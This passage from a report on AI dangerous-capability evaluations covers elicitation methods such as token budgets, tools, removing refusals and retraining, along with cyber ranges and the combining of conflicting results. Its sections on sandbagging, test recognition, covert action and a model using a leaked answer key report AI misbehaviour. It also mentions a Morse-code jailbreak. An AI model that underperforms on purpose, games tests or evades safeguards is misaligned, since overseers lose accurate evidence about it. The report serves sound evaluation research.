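| Prompts | Can try many, but the developer may notice | Can try any number in private | Give the same tasks with different prompts |
| Tools and agent software | Can usually add their own | Can add their own | Add or replace one tool at a time |
| Computing budget | Pays the developer's prices, within account limits | Needs suitable hardware | Record the score at each level of spending |
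| Number of attempts | May lose the account after suspicious requests | Has no limit except cost | Count the tasks solved at least once in a given number of tries |
| Refusals | Has to get around them | Can train them away | Test a version that does not refuse |
| Further training | Possible only if the developer offers it | Possible | Retrain a copy and test it again |

A low score from the ordinary public version of a model may be adequate for a decision about access through an interface, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if someone stole the weights.

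### Prompts, tools and agent software

Small changes in wording can greatly affect a system's answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI finding on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on AISI's sycophancy scale differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. Sycophancy is not a dangerous capability, but the result shows that a score can depend heavily on phrasing that a tester might consider unimportant. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that some systems gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

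The effect of tools varies by subject. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss, whose weights the company was about to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the improvement they achieved in biology came from giving the system a web browser and removing its refusals. The browser hardly helped with hacking. The system did not try to use it 74% of the time, and found useful information only 4% of the time. The researchers also had the system propose several next steps and pick the best, which raised its hacking scores by no more than four points.

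Despite these results, better software might have helped. Wallace and colleagues found that the system often failed at hacking because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. Software that tracks progress and divides the work among several agents might correct some of these faults, but the researchers say they did not try it.

Testers can learn a lot about why runs failed by reading their records. A failure caused by a tool crash is not evidence about the system's ability. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a separate category for technical failures that made a run impossible to assess.

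### Computing budget

Developers and evaluators measure this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a system reads and writes, so a token limit restricts how long the system can work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what happens when testers raise this limit. They ran six systems, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results for hacking. All the systems used the same simple agent software, which had them repeatedly reason, act and read the result. When a run grew too long for the system to keep in view, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

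| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
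| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between systems, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The small gains have different explanations. Testers already give systems generous budgets on the software benchmarks, so McFadyen and colleagues used less than double the upper end of the usual range. On HealthBench they multiplied the budget by more than 600, and scores still barely rose.

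AI systems solve more hacking tasks when they have larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Systems solved roughly 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Testers who stop at 2 million tokens to save money are therefore assuming that criminals would not spend about $10 on a run.

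The effect is larger when the results are expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading systems' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at 80% reliability. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer systems also make better use of a large budget. For systems released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a test with a low limit can understate both capability and how fast it is growing.

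AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for one purpose, tracking a trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest systems succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for that purpose, but using it to rule out a capability would be a serious mistake.

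### The Last Ones, a simulated network attack

The Last Ones, an AISI test described in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), is the clearest example of what a low limit can hide. AISI built it because even expert-level capture-the-flag exercises test skills in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across many computers.

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The AI system being tested must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a mock company by exploring the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details and moving from one computer to another. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues report results for five systems released between September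 2025 and April 2026. Each made five attempts of up to 100 million tokens, using the same kind of simple agent software and a standard set of security tools. The software indicated whether the system had completed the whole task but gave no credit or hints along the way.

No system that AISI tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester using the usual limit of 2.5 million would have recorded no completions, however capable the system. Even 100 million tokens was probably too few, since three of the five systems were still improving when they reached it. The other two levelled off, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) at a low score, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and the newest (Claude Mythos Preview) after completing most of the steps.

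The range can also overstate capability. AISI describes its two ranges (the other is called Cooling Tower) as small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. Nobody is watching for intruders, so a noisy method that would get an attacker caught in a real company can still work on the range. The average number of steps completed can also mislead, since a system that completes 20 of the 32 has not stolen the data. Five attempts per system are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Success on the range shows only that a system can attack an easy target, but failure with a large budget is fairly good evidence that it could not carry out a similar attack on a defended network unaided.

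### Number of attempts

Testers can spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61% with ten attempts. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The three newest systems did slightly worse there with ten attempts, because each attempt was too short. A tester who wants to know the most a system can do should try both approaches.

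Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked. McFadyen and colleagues let each system submit many answers to the same question and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25 points when the system received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. A hacker gets this feedback from the attack itself, which either works or fails. A novice with a list of suggestions for a failed biology experiment has no such feedback, so counting any correct answer as a success could overstate the danger.

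Besides costing money, repeated attempts can expose an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their existing scores that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking exercises. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own computers, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

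### Refusals and further training

If testers count a refusal as a failure, they can underestimate what a model is able to do. On one set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it always refused. A version trained not to refuse scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. gpt-oss never refused a hacking test, so removing refusals made no difference there.

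When users can reach a system only through an interface, a version that does not refuse shows roughly the most they could gain by getting around the system's refusals. Developers cannot foresee every way around those refusals. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, a loophole people discovered only after the system's release.

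When a model's weights are published, testers also have to consider what retraining could add. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues first described the adversary they had in mind, a technically skilled group with strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

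In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, though the system still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In hacking, retraining produced a small improvement that could have been chance, and the system completed none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and the comparison contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

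The study is a good model of how to define the gap, but its estimate is probably too low. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their agent software was simple. They also did not retrain the rival open systems, so they may have misjudged how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Later work suggests that gains from retraining can be considerable. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that retrained open systems closed about 25% to 39% of the gap to a stronger system on tasks related to chemical weapons.

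The gains from separate sources do not simply add up. A browser does not help a system that refuses to answer, and on HealthBench repeated answers helped but longer runs did not. After measuring each source alone, testers should combine the best settings and run the test again.

### Extrapolating to a larger budget

Testers often cannot afford to spend as much as an attacker might, so they have to estimate from cheaper runs what the system would achieve with the larger budget. Suppose a system solves 22% of a set of hacking tasks with 5 million tokens per task and 34% with 50 million. The developer will not release the system without extra safeguards if a criminal group could reach 50%, and it thinks the group could use 500 million tokens per task.

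If each tenfold increase adds 12 points, as the first one did, the score at budget *B* is

*S* = 34 + 12 × log₁₀(*B* / 50 million).

At 500 million tokens, the line gives 46%, just below the limit. It reaches 50% at about 1.1 billion tokens, which would cost a little over $200 per task if costs grew in proportion from AISI's average of $10 at 50 million. For several reasons, the developer should not conclude from the 46% estimate that the system passes.

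A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the line is right. The scores also contain random error, and because the forecast equals twice the higher score minus the lower one, it doubles any error in the higher score. If the testers made one attempt at each of 100 tasks and took the lower score from an earlier point in the same runs, the 95% interval around the 46% forecast would run from about 32% to 60%. Separate runs for each budget would make the interval wider.

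The true curve may also flatten. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by measuring the slope over the last doubling of the budget. In the example, the line implies a score of about 30% at 25 million tokens. If the testers check their records and find 33%, the last doubling added only one point. At that rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add 3.3 points, giving 37% instead of 46%. A larger budget may not help at all when a system lacks something that more time can't supply. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, but not reliably on a test of defensive work, where agents often kept running searches after they had missed the key evidence.

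The curve can also bend upwards. If many of the unsolved tasks need at least 100 million tokens, the score will barely rise before that point and then jump, as completions of The Last Ones did. A different tool or a new way of dividing the work could give the system a different curve.

Because the forecast is so uncertain and so close to the limit, the developer should either run the expensive test on a sample of the unsolved tasks or assume that the system exceeds the limit. Extrapolation is more useful when the forecast is far from the limit. If the scores had been 2% and 3%, even a steep bend would probably have left the system well below 50%.

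Irregular proposes another guide to choosing a budget, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs with little chance of succeeding. An attacker trying to save money would choose the budget where it is lowest. A government with a particular target would spend well beyond that, so testers concerned about such users should too.

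### Testing the methods of elicitation

Testers who fail to draw out an ability usually cannot tell whether they missed it or it was never there. Greenblatt and colleagues checked methods for drawing out abilities by testing them on an ability they had hidden. They trained systems to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker system otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability by further training, without the password. Since they knew how well each system performed with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had recovered.

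Training on good examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the examples were often wrong, training recovered less, however many there were. When testers could judge answers but not write good ones, rewarding the better answers still recovered most of the hidden performance in many cases. The method is therefore least dependable when a system can do things that its testers can neither demonstrate nor judge.

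*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the exercise harder by adding an opposing team. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, prepared five systems, two of which hid part of their ability, and gave the other three odd but harmless habits as distractions. Another team had to identify the two. With 160 hours and no retraining, it classified only one of the five systems correctly, missing one of the two that hid an ability and wrongly flagging all three that did not. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the systems, it classified two correctly.

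Detection went poorly, but training on one correct answer to the test in question restored the full performance of both systems that had been hiding it. Training sometimes also improved systems that had not been hiding anything, so an improvement did not prove that a system had been holding back. This matters less for a decision about release, because the developer needs to know what the system can do, and the score after training is better evidence of that than the score before, whatever the reason for the difference.

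However, training may teach a system something new instead of revealing a capability it already had. Someone with the weights could train it the same way, so the higher score is the right one for deciding whether to publish them. That score may be too high for deciding whether to offer access through an interface without retraining, so a result that stays below the limit even after training is especially reassuring in that case.

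Newer methods include adjusting a system's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this recovered as much hidden ability as further training did in eleven systems. Training on correct examples is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

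All these experiments are limited because the researchers planted the hidden ability themselves. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked by a password may be easier to recover than one that a system withholds for reasons of its own. They also had only ten systems, including those in a practice round, and used tests with clear right answers. In their study, training on tasks where a system was *not* underperforming did nothing to restore the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one group of problems often unlocked others, but their systems had been underperforming on the training problems too. Testers therefore cannot rely on training a system on a harmless task to reveal its ability at a dangerous one. They may need correct examples of the dangerous task itself, which can be hard to obtain and unsafe to write down.

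### Systems that recognise a test

When a system behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use, Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference the Evaluation Differential:

*ED* = *P*_T − *P*_D,

where *P*_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and *P*_D is its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their worked example, a system schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and a system that seemed to pass has failed. The same arithmetic applies to the success rate on a dangerous task.

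An overall average does not show whether a system performs differently in test-like and ordinary conditions. If half the trials are test-like and half are ordinary, a system that succeeds in every test-like trial and no ordinary one has the same average as a system that succeeds half the time in both. Testers have to vary the conditions and compare the results for each.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers looked inside the company's AI systems for signs that they recognised they were being tested. The researchers found such signs in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to take part. These figures do not show whether recognition changed the systems' behaviour. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert actions by AI systems provides stronger evidence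 that it can. When the researchers suppressed a system's reasoning about whether it was in a test, it acted covertly more often.

For a capability evaluation, recognition can push the score either way, and the two cases call for different responses.

Some test scores overstate capability. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the oddly specific questions in a web-research test that they came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, then found the answer key and used it. The resulting score was a poor measure of how well the system would research an ordinary question, although finding the key itself took research skill. A system can also raise its score by exploiting the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a system allowed up to 999 submissions could have found the answers by guessing. When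 Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on hacking challenges with web access, they blocked sites that published solutions, and they saw no cheating.

An inflated score can cause a false alarm, but it will not clear a dangerous system. If a system stays below the limit even with a leaked answer, the conclusion that it falls short is stronger. To rule a capability *in*, testers have to read the records of the successful runs and check that each success was real.

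Deliberate underperformance, which makes scores too low, is the more dangerous case because it can lead a developer to release a system that it would otherwise have restricted. AISI reported in December 2025 that systems could sometimes underperform when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and systems have become much more capable since. Reading the records is also less helpful here because a system that hides an ability well looks like one that lacks it, as Taylor and colleagues' game showed.

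Evaluators often cannot compare test conditions with ordinary ones for dangerous tasks, because those tasks may exist only as tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that, when a fair comparison is impossible, evaluators treat the difference between the two conditions as undetermined and weaken their claim. Testers who saw the system do a task can still claim that it can, but a claim that it cannot needs separate support. The best support now available is retraining the system on correct examples.

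### Can evaluators match years of effort by users?

Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on capability. In practice, a developer tests a system for a few weeks, but after release thousands of people may spend years finding better ways to use it. DeepMind's researchers accept much of this. They think there will always be some way to improve a system's performance, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. They considered requiring more effort than any attacker would make, but thought this was probably too cautious and a poor use of resources.

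Evaluators have advantages that most users lack. They can test a version of the system that does not refuse requests, retrain it, pay for very long runs and tell it when it has succeeded. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match. These advantages may well outweigh the extra time available to a lone criminal who can only use the system through an interface. They matter less when the attacker is a government that has stolen the weights, and outside evaluators may not have them at all.

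Developers can also leave a safety margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* answers Barnett and Thiergart by recommending that decision-makers treat test results as lower bounds and leave conservative margins, but it does not say how large the margins should be. AISI's results suggest that they should be generous, since raising the token limit alone made the time horizon about seven times longer. A developer worried about attacks that take an expert ten hours would have been wrong to think a two-hour horizon comfortably safe, because a sevenfold increase brings it to about fourteen hours. Developers should therefore base the margin on measured gains in the same subject, not on a round number that seems cautious.

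The remaining precaution is to set a date for retesting. Suppose that, in the invented example, the price of tokens halves every year. Each year the same money would buy twice as many tokens, adding about 3.6 points to what the criminal group could achieve. Starting from 46%, it would reach the 50% limit after about 13 months, even if nobody improved the system or its tools. Some events should bring the date forward. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one did markedly better, so a developer should not assume that results for an early version still hold for the released version. New agent software or a new training method would be equally good reasons to retest.

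Together these precautions make a reasonable case for relying on the test when a system stays behind an interface. They make a much weaker case when the weights are published, because a later test cannot undo publication. The margin would have to cover every improvement users might make for as long as the weights remained useful, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how large that margin should be.

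## Interpreting disagreement between evaluations

Test results for the same AI system often conflict. The system may solve most of one set of hacking tasks but few of another, or do well when one evaluator tests it and badly when another does. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the high result or the low one, or to combine them. Climate scientists have argued about a similar question for more than twenty years, because dozens of climate models project different amounts of warming.

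### Why a group of climate models is not a sample

Climate scientists call a group of models used to study the same question an ensemble, and they call the range of the models' results its spread. The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run their models under shared conditions and publish the output. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutions.

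According to *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019), researchers hope that agreement between models means a result is robust and, more ambitiously, that the distribution of results approximates the probability of each outcome. The way the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) gathers its models supports neither hope. Any centre with the resources and the interest can contribute, so the collection is what scientists call an "ensemble of opportunity", not a random sample of all the plausible ways to represent the climate. If 20 out of 25 models projected a drier summer in some region, that would not mean an 80% chance of a drier summer.

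Nobody has the job of exploring the extremes, either. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, point out that scientists tune each model to give the most accurate projections they can. The result is, in Parker's words, which they quote, "a collection of best guesses", and it may leave much of the plausible range empty. The spread can also be too wide if the models have different kinds of serious faults.

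The models are also related to one another. British and French models share an ocean component called NEMO, and models from the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway use the same method to calculate how radiation passes through clouds. Some centres submit several versions of one model, so they get extra weight in a simple average.

Developers usually run the capability evaluations that already exist, and people build evaluations for whatever they can score easily. A set of fifteen hacking benchmarks may contain twelve collections of short exercises and nothing that tests whether a system can stay hidden inside a defended network. The share of tests a system passes is therefore not the probability that it is dangerous. The same caution applies to any range of estimates that comes from whichever methods were available, such as METR's estimates of how much AI has accelerated research.

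### What agreement shows

Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examines what scientists may conclude when present-day climate models all support the same interesting hypothesis about future climate. She considers arguments that the hypothesis is then likely to be true, that scientists should be much more confident in it, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. She finds that none of these arguments works for these models.

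The argument for truth is the easiest to apply to AI. If all the models agree and at least one of them is right, then the hypothesis is true. But scientists need a reason beyond the agreement itself to think that at least one is right, because all the models could share a mistake. Similarly, if fifteen tests all suggest that an AI system lacks an ability, they are correct provided that at least one of them would have revealed the ability if the system had it. The developer's case then depends on the test with the best elicitation, and the other fourteen may add very little.

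Others are less pessimistic than Parker. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement can support a conclusion when the models in the group also have independent empirical support. Dethier accepts that agreement may be weak evidence, but thinks the problem is the reliance on agreement rather than the models, and expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative. Lloyd's condition is hard to meet for dangerous capabilities, since few tests have been checked against external evidence. Dethier's suggestion is more useful to evaluators, who can learn a lot by finding out why two tests disagree.

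### The hot models

CMIP's sixth phase (CMIP6) forced climate scientists to decide what to do about models that disagreed with the rest on climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), by scientists who had raised the problem in *Nature*, reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C and that 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation.

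*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, notes that these models represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and performed more than acceptably on many measures. Their developers considered them at least as good as earlier versions. Under the usual practice, which scientists call "model democracy", each would have counted as much as any other model.

Other evidence counted against the very sensitive models. Studies found that they reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. A 2020 review combined historical observations, evidence from the distant past and studies of physical processes, and concluded that the likely range of sensitivity was narrower than scientists had thought. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, put the likely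 range at 2.5°C to 4°C.

The IPCC therefore stopped relying on the plain average of the CMIP6 models for its main projections of global temperature. It combined three analyses that weighted models by their agreement with observed warming, then added a simpler model tuned to the assessed climate sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, its projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than that average.

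Giving every climate model equal weight worked tolerably well in earlier ensembles, largely because their range of sensitivities happened to match the other evidence. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, says that treating an ensemble as a probability distribution makes no sense, though its author admits to having done it. A method with a good record can fail when the set of models changes, and a rule for averaging AI test results could fail in the same way when a new generation of systems arrives.

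Scientists kept the hot models for some purposes. Carbon Brief suggests leaving out models with unrealistic sensitivity when projecting likely warming by a given date. Its preferred screen, which uses the warming a model shows while carbon dioxide is still rising, removes about 40% of the models. But a model that warms too fast may still represent rainfall well. For questions about rainfall or heatwaves, researchers can examine every model at the same level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reaches it. Drought risk in the North American southwest, for example, is very uncertain but has little to do with a model's sensitivity. The hot models are also useful for studying unlikely disasters, because the chance that the true sensitivity is above 5°C remains greater than 5%.

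Whether a disagreement matters depends on what the results will be used for. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard note in *Climate Models for Guiding Action* that climate models differ greatly on rainfall around the Great Lakes. This is a serious problem for anyone planning the region's water supply, but it may not matter to someone estimating global sensitivity.

Scientists had good reason to discount the hot models because they had evidence against them from outside the ensemble. Earlier reasons for discounting models were sometimes worse. Katzenberger and colleagues report that one well-known weighting method penalised models for being far from the average, and that the IPCC's third assessment left out two models because they projected extreme warming. Being far from the average is a poor reason to exclude a model when the others may agree because they share code. Likewise, an evaluator who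 finds one alarming hacking result among ten mild ones should look for a specific fault in it before setting it aside.

### How many independent evaluations are there?

Counting results overstates the evidence when they agree because of shared errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, which a standard formula can estimate.

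Suppose *n* tests each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance *σ*², and the correlation between the errors of any two tests is *ρ*. The variance of their average is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

If the errors were independent, the average of *k* tests would have variance *σ*²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent tests:

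*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With 15 tests and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 15/9.4, or about 1.6. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 1.67. Five tests already provide about 1.5.

The formula assumes that every pair of tests has the same correlation. If the correlations differ, the formula still works for a plain average of the tests when given the average correlation, but a plain average may be a bad way to combine them. Suppose 14 of the 15 tests are near-copies with identical errors and the last is independent of them. The plain average is only as informative as 1.14 independent tests. Counting the 14 copies as one test and giving the last test equal weight raises that to 2.

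In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to AI judges, which are commonly used to grade long answers. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, gave almost the same number. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

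AI judges from different companies may still make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Asking one system again may add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by the same system provided as much evidence as between one and two independent ratings.

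The effective number measures the systems' independence, not their quality. Hossain and colleagues got an effective number of 3.8 when they combined six leading systems with five weaker ones, compared with 1.4 for the three leading systems. But the majority vote of those three was right more often, 93.3% of the time against 91.5% for the larger group.

### Correlated errors and correlated scores

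The correlation in the formula is between the tests' *errors*, meaning the differences between what they indicate and the truth. The correlation between their *scores*, which anyone can calculate from a leaderboard, is no substitute, because scores should be correlated if the tests measure the same ability. Two perfect thermometers, for example, always give the same reading. Similarly, Abramowitz and colleagues note that climate models should resemble one another in one respect, since they should all resemble the real climate.

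Correlations between scores show how many distinct things a set of tests measures. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that the six scores on a public leaderboard behaved like about 1.7 separate measurements. Two of the six benchmarks ranked systems almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. One of those two could probably be dropped without much loss, but the correlation does not show how often both are wrong about the same system.

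Score correlations also depend on which systems are compared. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark were positively correlated across all 4,576 systems on the leaderboard, but negatively correlated within a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in the systems' size, which Kearns also had to allow for.

To measure how errors are correlated, evaluators need to know the truth. Climate scientists can compare their models with past weather. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, did this for 24 models and 35 features of the climate, such as rainfall and cloud cover. After removing the pattern of error that the models shared, they found that the 24 were worth about 7.5 to 9 independent models. When they left the shared error in, one of the same methods gave between three and four.

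The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone worried that all the models are wrong in the same way, and it is also the better guide for evaluators of AI. If fifteen hacking tests all use the same small token limit, they will all understate what a system can do, and that shared error could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. The effective number can fail to reflect this error. If every test understates every system by ten points, the errors do not vary from system to system, so they show no correlation, but the average is still ten points too low.

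For dangerous capabilities, evaluators rarely know the truth well enough to calculate *ρ*. They can estimate it roughly from what the tests share, such as agent software, an AI judge, authors or a public source of tasks. A figure like 0.6 is therefore an assumption, and evaluators should try several values. With fifteen tests, a correlation of 0.3 gives an effective number of about 2.9, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 1.2. Across this range, the fifteen tests are worth fewer than three independent ones, so the exact correlation hardly matters to the decision.

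### Finding out why evaluations disagree

Two evaluations can disagree without either being wrong, since a score depends on how the evaluators ran and graded the test as well as on the AI system. Evaluators should find out what caused the disagreement before combining the results. The table lists six common causes.

| Cause | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different versions of the system | The test dates differ, or only one version had safeguards | Run both tests on the same version |
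| Different elicitation | The evaluators used different prompts, tools or token limits | Exchange the tools and settings and run both tests again |
| Noise | There were few tasks or few attempts | Calculate an interval for the gap, then repeat the runs |
| Saturation | All recent systems score near the maximum on one test | Compare the systems on harder tasks of the same kind |
| Contamination (test material in the training data) | The system does much better on old public tasks than on new ones | Write new tasks of similar difficulty |
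| Different abilities | The gap survives the other checks and appears in other systems too | Compare what the tasks require, and see which test predicts results outside it |

Differences in version are the easiest to check, since the evaluators need only compare their records. Checking whether noise could explain the disagreement takes a short calculation. Suppose one evaluator reports that a system solved 30 of 50 tasks, and another reports 23 of 50 on a different set of tasks. The gap is 14 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 33, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

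To separate elicitation from ability, evaluators can exchange their methods. Suppose evaluator A gets 20% on its own tasks and evaluator B gets 48% on its own. They then run each set of tasks with the other's agent software and token limit:

| | A's software and limit | B's software and limit |
|---|---|---|
| A's tasks | 20% | 45% |
| B's tasks | 22% | 48% |

B's software and limit add about 25 points on either set of tasks, while the choice of tasks changes the score by only two or three. The evaluators disagreed because A had not drawn out the system's full ability, so A's lower score should not count in a decision about what the system can do. If each score had stayed the same after the evaluators swapped software and limits, the tasks would have been the cause.

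Two evaluations can appear to disagree about progress because one of them is saturated. If a new system scores 98% on an old test where its predecessor scored 97%, and 45% on a harder test where its predecessor scored 20%, the old test is not evidence that progress has stalled, because scores on it had almost no room to rise. A very hard test can hide progress among weaker systems, because every system scores close to zero until one scores much higher.

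Contamination is harder to establish, because a drop in scores on new tasks may only mean that the new tasks are more difficult. Evaluators can check by giving both the original and new tasks to people, or to an older system whose training ended before the original tasks were published. If they score equally well on both sets but the new system scores lower on the new tasks, memorisation is the likely explanation.

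Evaluators should conclude that two tests measure different abilities only after checking the other possible causes of the disagreement. This explanation is the most comfortable one because it lets them accept both results without repeating any work, but it is sometimes right. Expert-level scores on virology questions and the weak effect of AI in the laboratory trial differed partly because the first measured how well AI answers questions and the second measured how well it helps a novice do the work. When the tests do measure different abilities, evaluators should ask which ability the decision depends on instead of trying to settle which result is correct.

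### Ways of combining results

Once evaluators understand a disagreement, they can average the results, build a weighted index, rely on the highest credible result or report each result separately. The best method depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

An average works best when the tests measure the same thing in the same units and are as likely to err high as low. The average of many climate models often matches observations better than most single models do, because some of their errors cancel. But averaging also hides extremes, and Katzenberger and colleagues warn that it can lead people to underestimate risks such as heavy rainfall. Averaging is a bad way to rule out a dangerous capability. If a system solves 5% of a set of tasks with poor tools and 40% with good ones, the average of 22.5% understates what an attacker could do, because the attacker will use the good tools. Poor elicitation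 lowers scores and seldom raises them, so adding more careless tests makes the average more misleading.

A weighted index can correct for some of this by giving less weight to poor or duplicate tests. In 2017, Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed weighting climate models more heavily the closer they come to observations and less heavily the closer they are to other models. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a finding that choosing models for performance alone, ignoring how similar they are, can produce a worse average than choosing at random.

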